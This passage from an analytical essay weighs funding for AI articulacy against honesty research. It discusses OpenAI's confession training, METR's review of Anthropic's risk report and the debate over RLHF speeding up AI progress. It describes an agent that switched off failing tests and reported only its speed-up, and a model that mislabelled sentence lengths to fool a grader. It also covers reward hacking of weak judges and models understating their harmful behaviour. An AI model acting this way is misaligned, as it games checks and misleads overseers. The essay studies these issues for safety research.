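Suppose an articulacy project would prevent four serious failures and an honesty project of the same cost would prevent ten. A charity with a fixed safety budget should fund the honesty project, because all the money for either project would come from that budget. But suppose a company's product budget covers 90% of the articulacy project and its safety budget covers the other 10%. That safety money would have prevented only one failure if spent on honesty, so funding the articulacy project prevents three more failures overall.

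The objection is therefore strong when both kinds of work need the same staff and budget. A safety team may have only two or three people who can design a training reward that models don't exploit, and those people cannot design one for clarity and one for honesty at the same time.

The objection is weak when customers' money funds the work, as it apparently did when Anthropic fixed Claude Fable 5's prose. It is also weak when one small team can build a benchmark in a few months, or when the people involved would not otherwise have worked on safety. For example, a technical editor who writes good scoring rules for summaries probably could not have designed an experiment on models' hidden objectives.

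A public benchmark could displace far more work after its release than while it is being built. Suppose three people spend a year building one, and five companies then assign four people each to raising their scores. If half of those twenty would otherwise have worked on honesty, honesty research would lose ten person-years every year. Dylan, who proposed the benchmark, wants companies to compete on it, so this loss would grow with the benchmark's success.

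Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a worker has several tasks competing for attention, rewarding the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others. Clarity is hard to measure, but it is easier to measure than truthfulness because a reader can judge it from the report alone. A benchmark that also scored accuracy and omissions would draw some of the effort back to truthfulness.

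If companies have as little commercial reason to improve articulacy as Dylan's post suggests, they may assign few people to the benchmark, which would then do less good but also displace less other work. Nobody has published evidence that a company moved staff from honesty work to clarity work, and outsiders can't see the budgets. A company could find out whether it had done so by recording what its clarity team worked on before.

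### A second report rewarded only for honesty

The money might be better spent on training models to admit what they did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this. After the model answers a user, the developer's software asks it for a second text, called a *confession*. In it, the model lists every instruction its answer should have followed, including those the user only implied. It then assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about.

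A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

The agent that sped up the invoice program could still tell the manager only that the program now takes twelve minutes. In its confession, the agent would list "keep the existing tests passing" as an implied instruction and admit that it had switched off two failing tests. The manager would benefit only if the company showed them the confession or had someone else act on it.

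A simple calculation shows why the separate score matters. Suppose the agent has cheated, and the grader would discover this unaided with probability $p$. In ordinary training, where discovery costs the agent a reward of $L$, admitting the fault costs $L$ for certain and hiding it costs $pL$ on average. Hiding is better unless discovery is certain. If the confession instead earns 1 when the grader finds nothing dishonest in it and 0 otherwise, the expected rewards are

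$$\text{admit: } 1, \qquad \text{hide: } 1 - p.$$

Admitting a fault is now better whenever the grader has any chance of discovering it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain their optimism about the method in a January 2026 follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, they compare it to an "anonymous tip line", except that the informant reports itself and keeps the reward.

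### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, then ran it on tests that were unlike its training data and designed to provoke it into cheating, breaking instructions, inventing facts or scheming. Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure is easy to misread. As OpenAI defines it, it is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher:

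$$P(\text{no confession} \mid \text{misbehaviour}) = \frac{0.044}{P(\text{misbehaviour})}.$$

If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it failed to confess 11% of its misbehaviour. The rate in everyday use could be higher or lower, because the tests were meant to bring out bad behaviour.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model decided it could only approximate this, but it labelled each sentence with the required number anyway, which could fool a grader that did not count. The model admitted in its confession that the sentences did not have the right lengths. The labels were clear but false, so training for clarity would not have helped.

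OpenAI also used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The weak judge rated the main answers more and more highly while a stronger judge found them less accurate. But the confessions became more honest, apparently because telling the truth was the easiest way to satisfy even a poor judge. By the end, the model confessed in nearly all the cases where it had broken its instructions.

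OpenAI's result matters for the choice between honesty and clarity because it suggests that a weak grader does less damage when it only rewards admissions. A clarity grader who sees only the report might teach a model to write convincing falsehoods, as the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues suggested.

The method also worked when the model wrote out no reasoning before its answer. This helps because training a model's reasoning text to read well could make that text less useful for monitoring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz already lists grading pressure on reasoning text among the issues at Anthropic.

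### Where confessions may fall short

Confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. OpenAI calls its work on them a proof of concept, done with relatively little data and computing power. Almost all the missed cases came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Neither more honesty nor better writing would fix such failures.

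A critic replying to *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post on LessWrong, expects the method to help with early powerful systems, especially against blatant cheating, but much less with systems far more capable than people. If such a system confesses to nothing, or only to something trivial, checking the confession may be as hard as checking the original work. In the calculation above, $p$ would then be close to zero, and hiding a fault would earn nearly as much as admitting it.

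OpenAI would reply that a true account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than an invented one that satisfies a judge, which it calls a key assumption. The assumption is plausible for an agent that switched off two tests, because an invented account would have to fit the record of commands and error messages. It is less plausible for a strategy memo, where the model only has to write that its advice is sound.

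Confession training also takes effort that could go to other work. Even without it, current models usually admit their failures when asked. The training would still cover the cases in which they don't, and users would routinely get a full account without having to think of the right question. But a funder should count only the improvement over asking, which is smaller than the improvement over no confession at all.

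A supervisor needs an account of what a model did, and asking the model beforehand how it will behave is a poor substitute. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. When researchers described a situation and asked directly, the predictions were almost useless, with an average correlation of 0.04. The best of the abstract questions reached only 0.22. Models also understated their harmful behaviour, though most of the understatement disappeared when researchers asked about AI assistants in general.

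Other work suggests that honesty learned in training can extend beyond the training examples. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an experiment called Self-Report Fine-Tuning, in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden harmful objectives in tests meant to make them conceal those objectives. If training on simple examples can improve honesty about much more serious matters, the best alternative to articulacy work could be very valuable, which makes $C$ large.

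*Split Personality Training* also points out a possible drawback of OpenAI's method. Confession training changes the same weights (the numbers inside a model) that produce the model's ordinary answers, so it could in theory make the model worse at its job. The paper's own method puts the honest persona in an add-on that developers switch off while the model works, so training the persona cannot affect that work.

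Clear writing and confessions can also be useful together. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which have a hidden fault. It confesses to 45 of those faults and to 40 others that do not exist. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand each of the 85 confessions, the work takes about 14 hours. Clearer confessions that take six minutes each would reduce this to eight and a half hours. But this saving depends on first training the model to confess, and clearer writing does not help the reviewer find the five faults the model did not confess.

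### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside review is another use for the money. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page assessment of the dangers from the company's own models. One section covers the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acting against its developers' intentions could cause a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's guide for security specialists, the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

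Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour everywhere. It adds that if some of this turned out to be wrong, its precautions would probably contain much of the harm.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods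 would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the review as accepting the conclusion but questioning the method.

The low estimate relies on the models' limited capability, which is a temporary protection. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. As the models improve, the case for low risk will have to rely more on evidence about their alignment and the safeguards around them, the areas where METR found the report weakest.

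### Whether clearer writing would have filled the gaps

Clearer writing by Claude would have supplied almost none of the missing evidence, because describing an inadequate test well does not make it adequate. To be confident of detecting a dangerous model, Anthropic needs tests that have been shown to catch one. Someone has to design those tests, try them on models with known faults, and count the failures.

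Writing also cannot replace evidence that a company withholds. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report lowered METR's opinion of the company's safeguards, so people who read only the published text would have formed too favourable a view. For the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it said some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered, so in this case secrecy made the writing less clear.

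METR's earlier work also suggests that presentation was not the main problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March and found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, but METR wanted more analysis. People at Anthropic were responsible for the report, so the review is only indirect evidence about the value of better writing by models.

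Supporters of investing in communication skill can point to the length of the August report. One reader found its argument about misalignment so complicated that they wrote a separate explanation, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their own review as "relatively lightweight", and reviewers with little time benefit from text they can read quickly. At three minutes a page, the whole report takes more than nine hours to read, and cutting that time by a third would save about three hours. That is useful but small compared with the weeks a new experiment could take.

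Communication skill may matter more as AI systems take part in reviews. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude has to explain clearly any gap it finds, but readers also need to know that it has reported every gap, especially when it is assessing the risks from models like itself.

Outside review is also limited by access to internal evidence, and more money may not fix that. METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, a charity could have doubled METR's budget without getting it any more internal documents. The value of further funding depends on access, which Anthropic has since promised to improve. In November, METR had much greater access and could use staff time on evidence it could not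 see before, but both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of it.

### Communication skill in lists of safety priorities

Several prominent lists of what AI safety research needs do not list communication skill separately. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, then one of the field's largest funders, published *Request for Proposals: Technical AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. The closest area was "reward hacking of human oversight", in which models learn to exploit their supervisors' mistakes. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published the same winter, put honesty under scalable oversight but did not list clear explanation as a separate goal.

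The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million, left more room for research on AI communication. Its research areas included cognitive science, partly to find and reduce the limits of human supervision. A study of which explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes would fit there, but a project to make models' prose more pleasant to read probably would not.

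These lists are weak evidence about priorities today, because they all came out about a year or more before the complaints about Claude Fable 5. Dylan thinks AI companies may have become more concerned about articulacy since then. Anthropic's August report, a more recent but indirect comparison, does not list unclear writing by models among the limitations of its argument about misalignment. The limitations it does list include the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that dangerous traits appear suddenly as models grow, and that some harmful behaviour arises only in untested circumstances.

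A field's low place on a list also does not settle whether it should get the next grant. Lists rank whole fields, while a funder chooses between particular projects, and the tenth team working on honesty may achieve less than the first team working on explanations for human supervisors. This is a reasonable argument for a few small grants but a much weaker one for a large programme, because the first few projects in a neglected field tend to make the easiest gains.

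A funder who is unsure could let both kinds of project compete for the same grant. Applicants would take agents' work with known faults, apply their method, and count how many additional serious faults supervisors catch in a fixed time. If an articulacy project helped supervisors catch more faults for the money than confession training or a second reviewer did, that would answer the objection, at least for that kind of work.

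## Human feedback training and the spread of ChatGPT

A project to make agents' reports clearer could be the best candidate for a grant and still do harm. If customers hand more work to systems whose reports they understand, AI companies will earn more and attract more investment. More powerful systems may then arrive sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Safety researchers have already debated this kind of harm in the case of RLHF, which came partly from alignment work and helped turn language models into a product anyone could talk to.

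### From alignment research to a popular product

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and gives his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people judge an AI system's actions and train the system to take the ones they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do serious damage. But most researchers he talked to thought learning from costly human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in fixing its deeper faults. He worked on RLHF to get research on those faults started. His colleague Geoffrey Irving planned to begin with RLHF, then move on to debate.

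OpenAI first applied its alignment research to a product with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it might answer a question with more questions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where answers were supposed to use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

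The final training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out. Communication training would do something similar for an agent that does good work but explains it badly.

Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt an alignment technique that made models worse at useful tasks, and they welcomed the finding that RLHF reduced performance only slightly. Critics see a drawback in this, since a safety technique that companies adopt because it improves the product also helps them sell it.

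OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. John Schulman, who led its creation, told the interviewer Patel in 2024 that OpenAI's earlier models were hard to prompt and that the chat models were "clearly easier to use".

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, which may have brought powerful AI a few days closer. He calls this a wild guess, and it covers only his own involvement, not everything RLHF made possible.

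He argues that the work is worthwhile for several reasons. Researchers would struggle to study how RLHF fails until somebody has built it, and few people will be interested in fixing failures that nobody has seen. Debate and other more ambitious methods use the same technical components. Building a working system also teaches safety researchers how to put ideas into practice, a skill they will need for later proposals.

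He also doubts that delaying RLHF would have gained much useful time. He argues that other people would have developed it once it mattered commercially, and that training models to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer and then reacted more abruptly. He compares keeping AI inconvenient to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

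Christiano defends only some work on RLHF. He wants each project to address an important failure, and he is particularly keen on cases where a model seems to know something that it isn't telling people. By that standard, training an agent to report that it switched off two tests deserves safety funding more than training it to stop writing "RF pair". A project that helped people judge work beyond their expertise could also qualify.

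### What the critics say

In the most detailed reply under Christiano's post, a commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver estimates that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Oliver attributes at least half of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano thought $10 billion was a plausible share of all AI investment, which Oliver estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Oliver thought the launch had brought it 8 to 16 weeks closer. Oliver assumed that the extra money went more directly towards powerful AI than most investment does, and he worried even more about the number of companies joining the race.

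Oliver and Christiano also disagreed about whether someone else would soon have done the same. Oliver argues that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused company to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had largely built. He says people had argued beforehand that a lack of RLHF could not be holding back sales, because otherwise commercially minded researchers would already have been working on it. Christiano replies that Schulman's team would have built something equally good. Schulman told Patel that outsiders who could fine-tune the underlying model might have come "decently close", though only with several rounds of training.

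Oliver later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence that RLHF had been essential. Sydney became notorious for aggressive replies in early 2023, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training in general, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The case is weak evidence for Oliver's claim because the account of Sydney's training was a guess.

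This part of the dispute matters more for RLHF than for articulacy. Christiano himself attributes ChatGPT's success partly to OpenAI's decision to train it as a conversational assistant for ordinary users. He adds that it was easy to try and that people had not realised how good language models had become. So both sides accept that a model people could easily talk to spread quickly, and they disagree mainly about whether making one required RLHF.

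Another critic posed a dilemma in the comments on the same post. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answers that doing something sooner has real effects even if it was bound to happen, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is sound, but it applies to the harms too. Supporters of an articulacy project can't claim credit for achieving better oversight sooner and then dismiss faster adoption as inevitable.

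The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks Christiano only partly acknowledges the acceleration. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. Nielsen is torn, and doesn't conclude that people should stop, since researchers learn most from working on real systems.

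*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) later proposed asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. Better reports from commercial coding agents would mostly strengthen the companies, whereas a tool that explained a model's behaviour to outside auditors would do more for the rest of society.

A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* doubts that everything which advances alignment in isolation is worth doing, and describes AI development as a "multiplayer tech tree game". In many strategy games, each technology a player discovers opens the way to others. With several players, a discovery that would help one player in isolation may help rivals more. On this view, showing that articulacy helps oversight is not enough to justify investing in it, because less careful companies can use the same training data and benchmarks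 to sell their own agents.

### More delegation and more errors caught

Clearer reports increase delegation most directly where human review is the bottleneck. If clearer explanations let a reviewer cover 48 changes a day instead of 32, the company can give the agent 50% more work without giving up review.

Whether that makes the company safer depends on how many faults the reviewer catches. If the agent makes $N$ changes, a fraction $f$ of them have a serious fault, and the reviewer catches a fraction $d$ of the faults, the number that get through is

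$$U = N f (1 - d).$$

Suppose one change in sixteen has a serious fault and the reviewer catches half of these faults. Of 32 changes, two are faulty and one gets through. Of 48 changes, three are faulty, so the reviewer has to catch two of them to keep missed faults at one. A clear and honest report with the failed tests in its first sentence could easily help the reviewer do this. It might even reduce delegation, because a manager who reads about failures on refunds may decide not to give refunds to the agent.

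A manager who reads a clear but untruthful report from an AI gains confidence and delegates more, but catches no more faults than before. InstructGPT became easier to use and also made things up less often, but these improvements are not guaranteed to come together. Training AI for clarity without checking accuracy would therefore speed up its spread while doing little to improve oversight.

### How large the effect could be now

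ChatGPT had an unusually large effect because, as Christiano puts it, there was a big mismatch between what language models could do and what people thought they could do. Investors and large companies learned of the mismatch within months, and the race that worried Oliver is already under way, so more readable reports in 2026 could not produce a second surprise of that size.

Clear writing is also only one of the things that RLHF improved. InstructGPT followed instructions better and made things up less often, and Nielsen emphasises that ChatGPT was more polite than earlier chatbots, which had often been offensive. Any estimate of RLHF's effect on adoption therefore overstates the effect of clear writing alone.

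The cases from 2026 give only indirect evidence on whether unclear output still holds back adoption. Anthropic advertised Fable 5.1's clearer communication, so it presumably expected some customers to pay for it. But Every's staff kept using GPT-5.6 Sol despite its weak prose, because it was fast and easy to redirect. People use agents even though more than half of the replies that Jiang and colleagues tested were unusable. Clearer replies might therefore increase demand a great deal, or customers may care less about clarity than about cost and reliability. Schulman expected in 2024 that use would grow considerably even if the models stopped improving, as people worked out how to fit them into their organisations. Readable reports would help with that, but so would lower prices, fewer errors and access to a company's files.

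Christiano's figures allow a rough calculation. He guessed that a lasting rise of 2% to 5% in AI investment would bring powerful AI one to two weeks closer, or about three days for each percentage point. If clearer reports raise investment by $p$ per cent, and safety funding is responsible for a share $s$ of that rise because companies would not have made the improvement themselves, then

$$\text{speed-up in days} \approx 3ps.$$

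The table uses invented values of $p$ and $s$. Its last column applies Oliver's guess that money of this kind speeds up powerful AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment does.

| Case | Rise in investment ($p$) | Share due to safety funding ($s$) | Speed-up, Christiano's rate | Speed-up, Oliver's multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small evaluation of agents' reports | 0.2% | 0.2 | 3 hours | 9–14 hours |
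| Successful public benchmark | 1% | 0.5 | 1.5 days | 4.5–7.5 days |
| Extreme case | 5% | 1 | 15 days | 45–75 days |

The extreme case is hard to believe. If clear reports were worth 5% of all AI investment, companies would have strong reason to produce them without a charity's help, and $s$ would be far below 1. Oliver could answer that other companies were slow to build RLHF systems despite the method's value. But customers complained about Fable 5's writing within weeks, and Anthropic was advertising a clearer model within three months. A speed-up of hours or days seems more likely than one of months.

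Losing a few days may still do more harm now than it would have when Christiano began. He thought the acceleration did little harm partly because people were doing so little safety work each week in 2018. He also expects most of the effective safety research to happen when people can study systems close to being dangerous.

The calculation also leaves out AI companies' own research. If staff there can't review all the experiments their agents run, clearer reports would speed up the development of new models directly, whether or not investment rose. The case against clearer reports is therefore stronger for AI companies' research agents than for an agent that processes invoices. But errors in research on powerful models may also be the most dangerous to miss, so those are the reports that safety staff most need to understand.
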